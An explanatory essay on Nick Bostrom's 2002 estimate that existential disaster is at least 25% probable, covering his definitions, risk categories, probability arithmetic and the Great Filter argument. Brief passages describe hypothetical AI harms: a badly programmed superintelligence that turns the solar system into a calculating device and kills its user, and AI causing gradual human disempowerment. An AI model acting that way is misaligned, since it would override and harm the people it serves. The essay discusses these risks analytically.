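# Nick Bostrom's 2002 judgment that the probability of existential disaster is at least 25%

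## What Bostrom wrote and what he meant by existential risk

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the ways in which humanity could die out or permanently lose its chance of a good future. He called these dangers existential risks. Towards the end of the paper, he gave his view of the probability that an existential disaster will occur: "My subjective opinion is that setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided." He added that the best estimate might be considerably higher.

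Bostrom's estimate of at least 25% appears in section 8.6, "Weighing up the evidence". It follows a long list of hazards, including nuclear war, engineered viruses, self-replicating machines and a badly programmed superintelligence, and then a handful of general arguments about humanity's prospects that do not depend on any one hazard. He based the estimate on all of this material. Its meaning depends on how he defined a disaster and what he meant by probability, both of which he explains much earlier in the paper.

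### From a talk to a journal article

Bostrom first presented the paper's material in April 2001 in Palo Alto, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation concerned mainly with nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). He was then in Yale's philosophy department. On 12 May he told a mailing list that he had a "presentable version" of the paper. His announcement, *Existential Risks* (2001), includes an early abstract and a spoiler warning for anyone going to a conference in Berlin, where he planned to give the paper again. He also posted an undated notice, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, on Foresight's website. In it he described the text as an expanded version of his talk, asked for comments, and said it argued for a "substantial probability" that humankind would fall victim to one of the risks it covered. Neither announcement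 gives a percentage.

Bostrom's *Existential risks* (2002) appeared in the ninth volume of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Oxford University's archive record dates publication to 1 March 2002 and lists the article as peer reviewed. Much of the text is older. Bostrom says in a footnote that he wrote a passage on defence budgets before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and his website dates the first version to 2001, so either year may appear with the 25% figure.

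Two versions of the published text of *Existential Risks* are in circulation, and the sentence about 25% is identical in both. Bostrom's university is given as Yale in the journal's copy and as Oxford in the web page and PDF on his site, which also correct some errors. "Draughts" in a list of familiar dangers became "droughts", and the yield of the Hiroshima bomb went from 2 kilotons to about 16. None of the corrections affects the argument about probability.

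Bostrom had little earlier work to build on. He complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. The main exception he named was the philosopher John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996), which he called excellent and cited several times.

### Which disasters count

Bostrom begins by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group in danger, which can be one person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly the harm would affect each member of the group. A harm is endurable if people can recover from it or at least find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or irreversibly cripples them, so that they lose most of their chance of the life they wanted. This gives six kinds of risk, which Bostrom illustrates in a grid.

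| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | a stolen car | death |
| **Local** | a recession in one country | genocide |
| **Global** | thinning of the ozone layer | X |

Bostrom used "existential risk" to mean a risk that is both global and terminal. He formally defined it as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

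The part about potential follows from what Bostrom had already said about single lives. He counts permanent severe brain damage and life imprisonment as terminal harms, alongside death. A prisoner can survive and still lose the life he hoped for. By the same reasoning, humanity would suffer an existential disaster if it survived but lost nearly everything it might have become, even if nobody died. Bostrom later divides these disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and defines only bangs as sudden extinction.

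The part of the definition about annihilation refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, not specifically to *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom thought that humans might develop into what he called posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives. He counted the chance to do so as part of humanity's potential. If humans gave way to descendants of that kind, and the descendants flourished, the biological species might be gone, but this would not be an existential disaster under his definition.

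Bostrom distinguishes existential risks from other global risks mainly by their permanence. He excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade. He says that both would be extremely horrible, but humanity could eventually recover from either. He excludes a nuclear war between India and Pakistan for the same reason. It might be terminal for the cities most likely to be targets, which would make it a local terminal risk, but in his judgment it would not permanently destroy or block humankind's potential. Bostrom thought that an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union, however, had been substantially probable during the Cold War and that its effects might have lasted long enough to make it an existential risk.

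Bostrom is a little too quick, by his own standard, to exclude a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. He says that an all-out nuclear war is an existential risk if nobody can be sure it would *not* exterminate humankind. By the same test, excluding a regional war requires being sure that it could not draw in larger powers or start a collapse from which civilization never recovered. He gives no argument for that beyond the smaller size of the exchange. This makes little difference to the 25% figure, since a war with a tiny chance of permanent ruin adds only a tiny amount to the total, however it is classified.

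### Probability as degree of belief

Bostrom can treat uncertainty as enough for a risk because he defines the probability of a bad outcome as the best current subjective estimate of it. A subjective probability is someone's degree of belief given the available evidence, unlike a measured frequency such as the share of flights that end in a crash. Most of the serious existential risks have no frequency to measure, because nothing like them has ever happened to the human species.

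Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might start a runaway reaction and ignite the atmosphere. This later turned out to be physically impossible, so objectively there was never any danger. Bostrom still calls the test the first existential risk that humans created, because ignition had some probability given what was known then, and people can only base decisions on what they know at the time.

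Bostrom's 25% figure is likewise a claim about what the evidence supported when he wrote. Neither a million years of human flourishing nor a disaster next year would by itself show whether the figure was reasonable, just as the intact atmosphere does not show that it was foolish to worry that the first atomic bomb might ignite it.

A common way to measure a degree of belief is to ask at what odds the person would bet. Bostrom suggests in his first footnote that market odds could stand in for the best current estimate in other contexts. He points out that this doesn't work for human extinction, since nobody would be around to pay or collect.

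A subjective probability can still be criticized. Bostrom repeats a report that the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to shape early American nuclear strategy, was absolutely certain that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. President Kennedy reportedly once put the chance of war between the two superpowers somewhere between one in three and even. Von Neumann's certainty was a bad estimate even at the time, because no evidence available in the 1950s could have justified certainty that there would be a war or that it would kill everyone. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, makes the general point that probabilities in the sense of "credences, degrees of belief" can be more or less rationally defensible. The word "misguided" in the 2002 sentence is a criticism of this kind, because Bostrom is giving his personal opinion of what other people could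 reasonably believe.

### What the sentence commits him to

Bostrom does not say that the probability of existential disaster *is* 25%. He sets a floor. Anyone who puts the probability at 20% disagrees with him; someone who puts it at 60% does not, since he allows that the best estimate may be considerably higher. How much higher he leaves open, and he gives no single best estimate of his own. (Nor does his case for studying the subject need so high a number, as he says that even about 1% would merit serious attention.)

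Bostrom also gives no time period for the 25% figure. He mentions a time-scale of "a couple of centuries or less" in the next paragraph, but only to explain which risks are the greatest. The words "in this century" appear only later, when Bostrom (2009) restates the judgment in a shorter essay also called *The Future of Humanity*. Without a period, the 2002 figure cannot be compared directly with estimates for a particular century.

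Bostrom's probability of at least 25% has no end date, but it need not approach 100% just because nothing lasts for ever. In his discussion of the far future, he does not count it as an existential disaster if civilization runs out of usable energy and matter after using what it could reach over astronomical stretches of time, because humanity would by then have realised a good part of its potential. The estimate covers only futures that go permanently and drastically wrong.

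Bostrom's figure of at least 25% covers more than extinction. He uses "existential disaster" in the sense he gave it at the start, which includes outcomes in which people survive with their prospects ruined, although in the sentence just before the figure he writes of a disaster that "will do us in", which sounds like everybody dying. Extinction alone can be no more probable than this wider class of outcomes, and Bostrom does not say how much of the total it accounts for. Reporting that he gave humanity at least a one-in-four chance of dying out therefore attributes to him a stronger claim than he made.

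### Two ways to estimate the total

Bostrom describes two complementary ways to work out humanity's chances. What he calls the direct way goes disaster by disaster. One lists the specific things that could go wrong, gives each a probability, adds the probabilities up and subtracts the sum from one:

P(success) = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Here each p is the probability of one disaster on the list. With invented values of 10% for nuclear war, 5% for an engineered virus and 5% for everything else, the sum is 20%, which leaves an 80% chance of success. Addition is exact only if no two of the disasters can both happen. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95), or about 18.8%. The difference hardly matters when the probabilities are small, but it grows as they do.

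The arithmetic is easy compared with finding the inputs. Bostrom would have liked to know, for instance, how much harder it is to build a worldwide defence against self-replicating nanobots than to build the nanobots, and whether superintelligence will arrive before advanced nanotechnology. One can only guess at the answers, so an estimate by the direct method is no better than those guesses.

The indirect method instead infers humanity's prospects from general features of the world, such as the lack of any observed sign of extraterrestrial life. Bostrom knew of only a few arguments of this kind, but he valued them because they need far fewer guesses about the details of future technology and society. They have other difficulties, because several depend on observation selection effects, which are distortions of evidence that arise because only some situations contain anyone to observe them.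 For example, if some catastrophe wiped out life on nearly all Earth-like planets before intelligence could evolve, the few observers who did exist would all still look back on a long record of survival. That record alone would give them little reason to think that planets like theirs are safe.

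## The disasters he listed and why they yield no total

The direct method requires a list of disasters and a probability for each. Bostrom listed 23 entries in four categories, each of which includes a catch-all called "something unforeseen", but he published no probabilities for them. He put the entries in a rough order and added a few verbal judgments about whole categories, which is not enough information to calculate a total.

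### Eleven kinds of bang

A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life. Bostrom ranked eleven of them by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. He meant the order as a basis for discussion more than as a firm claim.

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. Shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
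4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered pathogen
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("gray goo")
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

The nanotechnology at the top of the list consists of bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on dirt or organic matter. Anyone who released them on purpose might destroy the biosphere. Bostrom worried mainly that a destructive nanobot looked considerably simpler to develop than a worldwide defence against nanobots, so there would probably be a period when people could build the weapon but not the defence. Governments would also find the technology hard to control, because it needs neither rare isotopes nor large, conspicuous factories. Even with a defence in place, states might race to build nanotechnological weapons, and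 each might see an advantage in striking first.

Accidents with the same technology come only sixth, because engineers could prevent them. They could, for instance, make the robots depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. But he doubted that armies would always accept such limits. Nuclear engineers could in principle have built only power stations, but countries also built nuclear missiles and put them on hair-trigger alert.

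Bostrom pointed out that the climatic effects of a large nuclear war were not well understood, and that future arms races could produce bigger arsenals than those of the Cold War. The world's plutonium stock had reached about 2,000 tons, some ten times the amount in warheads. The simulation entry depends on his argument that we may well be simulated minds. He knew it would look frivolous next to nuclear war, but thought it would be dishonest to leave it out until somebody refuted the argument.

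Bostrom's example of a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, is one that is asked to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked the question in the process. The mistake is to make a subgoal, such as solving the problem, the machine's highest goal.

A recent laboratory accident supported the fear of engineered pathogens. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest mice had produced a mousepox virus that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work openly. Bostrom imagined a tyrant or terrorist designing a human virus that combined high mortality with a long delay before infected people fall ill.

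Bostrom thought every disaster listed below "something unforeseen" was less probable than a danger nobody had yet thought of. Physicists had speculated that a particle accelerator might set off a bubble of destruction expanding at the speed of light, but cosmic rays already collide in nature at far higher energy densities without doing so. He kept physics disasters on the list mainly because physicists keep discovering strange things. He left out supervolcanoes, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and the loss of biodiversity, among others, because he thought them too unlikely to cause an existential disaster.

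Of the disasters on Bostrom's list, asteroid impacts have the most usable frequency. He cites an estimate that a body at least 1 km across hits Earth about once in 500,000 years, or 0.02% per century. An object would probably have to be 3 to 10 km across to kill everyone, so the risk of extinction is even smaller. Nearly all of a 25% total would therefore have to come from hazards with no comparable record of past events.

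### Crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In a crunch, human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity. Bostrom describes a collapse from which survivors can't recover because earlier generations have already burned the most accessible coal and oil. A world government might also use advanced surveillance or mind control to stop progress permanently. He also lists "dysgenic" pressures, in which less intellectually talented people might have more children until the species could no longer sustain an advanced civilization. He largely dismisses this possibility because measured IQ scores had been rising for a century and human evolution is too slow to matter before other changes overtake it. Finally, posthuman technology might prove too difficult to build.

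He judged a crunch much less probable than a bang. He advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking unless technological and economic development slowed substantially.

A shriek is a posthuman world that realises only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. One could come about if engineers learned to copy a human mind into a computer, which Bostrom calls uploading, before anyone built human-level AI. The copy could run faster and improve itself, and each improvement would make the next one easier. If this happened quickly enough, one person's copy might gain power over everyone else and arrange the world to suit its own tastes. A flawed superintelligence could also produce a shriek, as could a small group that controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals.

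Bostrom said that shrieks "appear to have substantial probability". He didn't compare their probability with that of bangs, and the word "substantial" is little help in estimating it, because he also applied the word to existential disaster as a whole. Both uses could mean at least 25% only if shrieks made up nearly all of the total probability or the total were well above 25%.

In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but then slowly loses what we value. Bostrom's main example, given in an appendix, is an argument about competition. Uploads and machine minds could reproduce almost instantly if they had the resources, so evolution among them could be very fast. Those that put everything into growth would outcompete those he calls hobbyists, which spend part of their resources on unproductive activities. The hobbyists might survive with a shrinking share of the total resources if property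 rights were nearly perfect. Otherwise they might die out, and the activities that replaced theirs might involve no consciousness.

A society could tax the non-hobbyists to protect the hobbyists, but less generous societies would outcompete it. Preventing the whimper might therefore require a single decision-maker at the highest level, which he calls a singleton. It could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

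The other specific whimper is conquest by technologically superior aliens, after humanity's descendants have spread across the galaxies. Bostrom says that both whimpers appear to have significant probability. He argues that evolutionary decline should be "a weighty concern" in long-term strategy because near-term choices might make it unavoidable, but that the alien threat can be left to later generations.

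Superintelligence ranks fourth among the bangs and appears twice among the shrieks. In a footnote on crunches, Bostrom also considers a limited superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. Superintelligence's rank among the bangs is therefore a poor guide to how much of the 25% he would have attributed to AI. Adding up the categories also takes some care, because a badly programmed machine could cause a bang or a shriek but should be counted only once.

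### How the definition enlarges the total

Because Bostrom's estimate covers four categories of disaster, the total can reach 25% while the chance of extinction stays much lower. As a made-up example, suppose someone treats the categories as mutually exclusive and gives 12% to bangs, 2% to crunches, 8% to shrieks and 3% to whimpers. These figures add up to Bostrom's minimum of 25%, but they include only a 12% chance of sudden extinction.

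Bostrom also counts "technological arrest", the permanent failure to develop advanced technology, as a disaster. Without technology, he says, the chance of avoiding existential disaster would be nil. A village society that lived in peace for a million years would still have suffered a crunch, because it would never have become posthuman. Many people would not call that future a disaster, and they could accept all his forecasts and still arrive at a lower total.

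He then raises a reading that would increase the total much further. Many people alive now would like to live long enough to become posthuman. If a desirable future must include as many of them as possible, a delay long enough for almost all of them to die would itself be a shriek. Even a smooth transition eighty years from now would then be a major existential risk, unless there was a breakthrough in life extension or many people had themselves frozen for later revival. In a footnote he says that, on this view, the roughly 150,000 deaths each day are part of a disaster already under way.

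Bostrom says that whether a long delay counts as an existential disaster depends on a deep question about value, which he does not try to settle. An eighty-year wait for posthumanity would have been an unremarkable forecast in 2002, and anyone who accepted it and counted such a delay as a disaster should have put the probability of disaster far above 25%. His figure makes more sense if long delays don't count.

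### The categories that replaced them

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom reclassified the disasters and dropped the names taken from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". He also replaced posthumanity as the dividing line with "technological maturity", the point at which a civilization has close to the greatest productivity and control over nature it could feasibly achieve.

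| 2002 | Nearest category in 2013 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction | Extinction need not be sudden, but it must come before technological maturity |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
| Shriek | Flawed realization | Now includes futures that start well but cannot last |
| Whimper | Flawed realization or subsequent ruination | The choice depends on whether the decline was unavoidable from the start |

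If the human species dwindled to nothing over several thousand years without ever becoming posthuman, this would count as human extinction in the 2013 scheme but fit none of the four categories defined in 2002. It would be too slow for a bang, a crunch requires human life to continue, and the other two categories require posthumanity.

Bostrom divides permanent stagnation into collapse without recovery, a plateau far below technological maturity, and an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding. None of these looks easy to cause. After a collapse, people would probably rebuild unless something prevented them. An endless cycle needs a cause that destroys civilization every time without ever killing everyone, and that recurs no matter how much each new civilization learns from the last. This reasoning fits the low weight he gave to crunches in 2002.

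Most of the old whimpers are now classed under flawed realization. Competition among machine minds and wasteful races to colonise space are examples of "ephemeral realization", in which a civilization reaches maturity with a fault that is bound to ruin it. Its counterpart is "unconsummated realization", in which mature technology is never put to much good use. One example is a rich world of machines without consciousness, where there may be nobody to enjoy the riches.

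Subsequent ruination covers only futures that start out sound and go wrong later. Although his list includes hostile aliens, Bostrom thought such futures might be very improbable, because a mature civilization could spread over many planets and would have superintelligent advice and fewer dangerous technologies left to discover.

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument that the value of a life does not depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. Under that assumption, he calls even a delay of several million years "brief", so the version of the shriek in which people merely have to wait too long no longer counts.

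### Combining the hazards

Changing the categories does not supply the missing probabilities. Even with them, a simple sum would be too high if some of the disasters could happen together. As an illustration, give the first seven bangs on his list invented probabilities of 8, 6, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1%, in that order. They sum to 28%. If they are independent, the combined risk is one minus the chance of avoiding all seven:

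1 − (0.92 × 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99) = 25.0%

The sum is three percentage points too high because it counts some futures more than once, such as those in which a nuclear war and an engineered virus would each have been enough to kill everyone.

Bostrom published no such numbers, only rankings and verbal weights. These seven percentages were chosen to give a total of 25%, and many other sets would fit his ranking just as well. Dividing each by ten would keep the order but lower the total to about 2.8%. The percentages also leave out the other four bangs and all the crunches, shrieks and whimpers.

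The probabilities can simply be added if each refers to the disaster that *actually* ends humanity's prospects, since only one can do so. But each probability then has to be smaller, because one disaster may prevent another from being the cause. A virus cannot destroy a species that a nuclear war has already destroyed, so an estimate of the danger from viruses that ignores all other hazards will be too high to add.

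Independence is a strong assumption too. War between great powers, for example, could lead to the use of nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and hastily built AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for conditions like this. A risk factor need not be a disaster itself, but it makes one more probable or weakens our ability to respond.

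A shared cause can lower the total without changing the overall probability of any single hazard. Suppose that there is a 50% chance of intense rivalry between great powers, and that each of the seven invented probabilities doubles if the rivalry occurs and falls to zero if it doesn't. Each hazard is as likely overall as before, but the combined risk falls from 25.0% to 22.4%, because the disasters now overlap more often and more futures have none. At the extreme, if the smaller disasters happened only in futures where the largest one also happened, the total would be 8%.

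So even knowing the probability of each hazard would give only a range for the total, here 8% to 28%, until someone also estimated how the hazards were connected.

### The ranking since 2002

Bostrom changed the order in a 2006 talk, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published as *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). Nanotechnological weapons were still first among the bangs, but superintelligence had moved up to second and nuclear war had dropped to fourth, behind simulation shutdown. He also added supervolcanoes, which he had excluded in 2002. He called his listing "to some extent arbitrary" and explained that it did not rank present dangers. Nanotechnological weapons did not exist yet, but they ranked high because they seemed a likely cause if an existential disaster ever happened.

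Molecular nanotechnology has advanced slowly. At CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed carbon atoms two at a time on a silicon surface at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Their largest pattern had 18 carbon atoms. Placing a single pair, their basic operation, worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or about 93%. At that rate, the chance of getting 100 placements right in a row would be roughly one in a thousand. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, had more success *removing* silicon atoms. Their redesigned molecular tool removed one in all 163 recorded attempts, and they used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, whose work on nanotechnology Bostrom had cited in 2002, are co-authors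 of both papers. These are real advances, but a self-copying robot the size of a bacterium would need billions of atoms in the right places and a way to feed itself outdoors. Deliberate misuse of such robots is hard to defend as the most pressing danger of 2026, though it could still be a serious one later. Notes by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), record that he still found deliberate "grey goo" and nanotechnological arms races the most troubling risks in the field.

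AI has a much better claim to first place than it had in 2002. AI systems now write software, do research work in many fields, and have begun to help with atomic-scale construction. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built one that can manipulate individual molecules, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). Bostrom's bang requires someone to build a superintelligence, give it the wrong goals, and leave it with enough power to act on them. Rapid progress is strong evidence about the first step and weaker evidence about the other two. A ranking of bangs also leaves out part of the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes human extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any meaningful influence over their future. Disempowerment could happen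 gradually, without an acute disaster, which would make it a crunch or a shriek in Bostrom's 2002 terms.

Engineered pathogens should probably rank higher than fifth. In 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses do not infect people, and designing one that could cause a pandemic would be a different and harder task. Still, scientists can now design whole viral genomes on purpose, whereas Bostrom's 2002 example was a virus that researchers had modified by accident. Mirror bacteria, a newer worry, would consist of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, so immune systems might fail to recognise them and natural predators might be unable to eat them. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal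 *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and argued that nobody should create them without compelling evidence of safety. They thought the necessary technology was at least a decade away. Bostrom's list did not include mirror bacteria, which slightly strengthens the case for his catch-all entry.

Asteroids belong lower on the list than they did in 2002, at least for the near future. Bostrom wrote then that astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the potentially hazardous bodies. NASA now estimates that surveys have found more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across, and none of those has a significant chance of hitting Earth in the next century. In early 2025 a newly discovered asteroid, 2024 YR4, briefly had an estimated 3% chance of striking in 2032, until further observations all but ruled it out. It is about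 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but far below Bostrom's threshold for extinction. NASA showed in 2022 that it could shift a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. Some risk remains, because comets from the outer solar system are harder to find in advance. According to IEET, Bostrom called the impact risk real but "knowably small" in the 2006 talk, and the surveys support that view.

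### What a new order does to the total

The total depends on the size of each probability, so the hazards can change order without changing the total. In the invented example, if superintelligence rose from 4% to 8% and deliberate misuse of nanotechnology fell from 8% to 4%, superintelligence would move up to first place and the combined risk would still be 25.0%.

If the probability for nanotechnology fell from 8% to 1% and the others stayed the same, the total would drop to 19.3%, below Bostrom's 25% minimum. If the probability for superintelligence then rose from 4% to 15%, the total would be 28.6%. Someone who thinks Bostrom ranked the wrong hazard first therefore can't conclude that his total was too high without also saying how much the probabilities of the other hazards should rise.

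Another reason slow progress has a limited effect is that Bostrom's 25% has no time limit. A technology that arrives in 2150 instead of 2050 can contribute just as much to it. The delay matters only if it makes the technology less dangerous, perhaps because people have built defences by then, or if some other event changes the outcome first.

Superintelligence could change the probability of a nanotechnology disaster. Bostrom thought it would be better to get superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could speed up nanotechnology enough to shorten the dangerous gap between the first destructive nanobots and an adequate defence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, the probability of a nanotechnology disaster should therefore fall. It would also fall if superintelligence killed everyone, since nobody would be left to misuse nanobots. Because the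 two probabilities depend on each other, anyone who raises the estimate for superintelligence without reconsidering the one for nanotechnology will get the wrong total.

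## The Great Filter: evidence from the absence of visible aliens

Bostrom's first indirect argument starts from the fact that nobody has seen any sign of life beyond Earth. We would see none if nearly every civilization destroyed itself soon after reaching our level of technology, so the absence of signs could be a warning about our own future. Bostrom took this argument seriously in 2002 but thought it revealed little about humanity's chances. It gives little support to his figure of at least 25%, although a discovery on another planet could make the argument far more important.

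### From an empty sky to an improbable step

The puzzle is called the Fermi paradox after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues in 1950 where everybody was. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) turned it into an argument about the future. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads through space: the right star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and an explosion of colonization.

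1. The observable universe contains about a billion trillion (10²¹) stars. Many have planets, and many of those planets are much older than Earth.
2. If even a few civilizations had begun to colonize space, they would have had time to spread widely and change what they reached in ways we could see.
3. We see nothing of the kind.
4. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a visible, colonizing civilization must therefore be extremely improbable. Hanson called this barrier the Great Filter.
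5. Humanity has completed every step but the last. If none of the completed steps was improbable enough to explain the empty sky, the last one must be.

The claim that colonizers would be widespread and visible is the most open to doubt. Bostrom (2008) defended it in *Where Are They?*, an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, by estimating how long colonization would take. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. Self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet within a couple of million years, and at a hundredth of the speed of light they might need twenty million. Both periods are short compared with the billions of years that evolution took on Earth. Even if most civilizations chose to stay at home, a single one that expanded could fill the galaxy.

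Hanson pointed out that if interstellar travel is impossible in practice, humanity would have good chances of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system. So even a filter that lies ahead of us need not be an existential disaster.

The filter also has to be enormous. Hanson showed this by spreading it evenly over eleven hurdles: about nine hard biological steps, the right sort of planet, and humanity avoiding both self-destruction and a permanent ban on colonization. If the chance of passing each hurdle is 1 in 100, the chance of passing all eleven is 1 in 10²², low enough to explain why none of 10²¹ stars has produced a colonizing civilization. In this illustration ten of the eleven hurdles are behind us, but we would still have only a 1% chance of passing the last, so having *most* of the filter in the past would not be enough to make us safe. If all of it lay ahead, our chance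 of ever starting a wave of colonization would be about 1 in 10²⁰, Hanson wrote in a mailing-list message, *Re: The Great Filter* (1996). He thought that most of the filter probably lay in the evolution of life and intelligence.

### Why the argument adds little to the 25%

In a three-paragraph section on the Fermi paradox, Bostrom accepted that a Great Filter exists and that if it isn't in our past, we must fear it in our near future. But he found several past steps that could be improbable enough to be the filter: the first self-copying molecules, the change from simple to complex cells, oxygen breathing and sexual reproduction. What biologists knew about evolution was consistent with a filter in our past. He concluded that Great Filter arguments "cannot tell us very much" about whether humans will become posthuman, although they might offer subtle hints.

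He didn't think all of these steps were equally good candidates. They were plausible mainly because each took a very long time, but a footnote explains why a long delay can be misleading. Oxygen breathing became useful only once the air held enough oxygen. Microbes took hundreds of millions of years to produce that much because iron and other materials kept absorbing it. The process was slow but almost certain to finish, so the delay doesn't suggest that the step was improbable.

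The 25% figure also doesn't seem to come from a filter argument. If a million civilizations in our galaxy had reached our stage and a quarter of them had then failed, the other 750,000 would have continued, and we should see some of them. A filter wholly ahead of us would imply a chance of failure very close to 100%. If the filter is wholly behind us, the chance of disaster has to be estimated some other way. The argument can therefore contribute to a middling figure only through the probability assigned to a future filter, which Bostrom didn't give. He did write that the indirect arguments *in combination* add important constraints, but said he had no room to elaborate.

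The absence of visible aliens is also not evidence for many of the disasters that Bostrom's 25% covers. In several of his shrieks and whimpers, a posthuman civilization spreads through space but realises little of value. Such a civilization would be as visible from a distance as a flourishing one, so the fact that we see none can't be a sign that civilizations usually end this way. The same holds for a superintelligence that kills its makers and then takes over other solar systems. If anything, the lack of visible aliens slightly lowers the total probability of disaster, because it makes conquest by a hostile alien civilization, one of Bostrom's whimpers, less probable.

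### How life on Mars would change the odds

Bostrom said his verdict would change dramatically if scientists found traces of independently evolved life, living or extinct, on another planet. He called such a discovery bad news and said finding multicellular life would be especially depressing.

Suppose there is a single filter, in one of four places. Taking the empty sky into account, someone gives 40% to the origin of life, 30% to the path from simple to complex life, 10% to the path from complex life to us, and 20% to a step still ahead. If the origin of life is the filter, a second origin in the same solar system is practically impossible. In the other three cases life starts easily, and there is, say, a 50% chance that it once started on Mars and left traces we can find. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the filter lies ahead, given such traces, is

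(0.20 × 0.5) / (0.40 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.30 = 33%

Fossils of complex life would also rule out the path from simple to complex life as the filter's location. If such fossils are equally probable in the two remaining cases, the ratio between those cases stays at one to two, and the probability that the filter is ahead of us rises to 67%.

If a filter ahead always takes the form of an existential disaster, and the chance of disaster is otherwise 10%, the starting total is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 28%.

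| Place of the filter | Before any search | Traces of life on Mars | Complex life on Mars | No life on Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 40% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| Simple to complex life | 30% | 50% | 0% | 21% |
| Complex life to us | 10% | 17% | 33% | 7% |
| Ahead of us | 20% | 33% | 67% | 14% |
| **Chance of disaster** | **28%** | **40%** | **70%** | **23%** |

Finding life on Mars would change the total more than finding none, because Mars is quite likely to be lifeless even if life starts easily elsewhere. The size of the change depends heavily on the starting beliefs. Suppose someone puts only a 5% probability on the filter being at the origin of life and 65% on it being between simple and complex life, with the rest unchanged. Finding Martian microbes would then raise their probability of a filter ahead from 20% to just 21%.

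The life would also have to have arisen independently of life on Earth. Meteorites from Mars have reached Earth, and they might have carried living cells. As Hanson noted, we would learn little if the two shared an origin.

### Disasters that nearly everyone would suffer

In his 2008 essay, Bostrom hoped that probes would find Mars completely sterile, and wrote that "no news is good news". He also asked what kind of disaster could serve as a filter, a question he had not addressed in 2002. A collapse isn't enough if the civilization can recover, because a species on a planet billions of years older than Earth could fail a thousand times and still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are also poor candidates, since some civilizations would escape them by luck.

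He thought the most likely candidate was some technology that virtually every advanced civilization discovers and that almost always leads to existential disaster. That would be a reason to worry more about inventions than about natural hazards, as he already did. However, a risk can be serious for humanity without being close to universal among civilizations. A 10% chance of nuclear extinction would be dreadful, but it would do almost nothing to explain why we see no aliens.

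Bostrom added that a filter in our past would not make us safe, because there could be another ahead. A barren Mars would give only "some grounds for hope". The essay does not change his earlier figure. It describes the kind of discovery that would raise it, but Bostrom reported none.

### Whether the silence is surprising

Three of Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute later argued that there was no paradox to explain. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, began with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy:

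N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

The factors in the Drake equation are the yearly rate of star formation, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets for each such star, the fractions of those planets that develop life and then intelligence, the fraction of intelligent civilizations that become detectable, and the number of years they remain detectable. People usually put in one best guess for each factor, which treats the guesses as certain.

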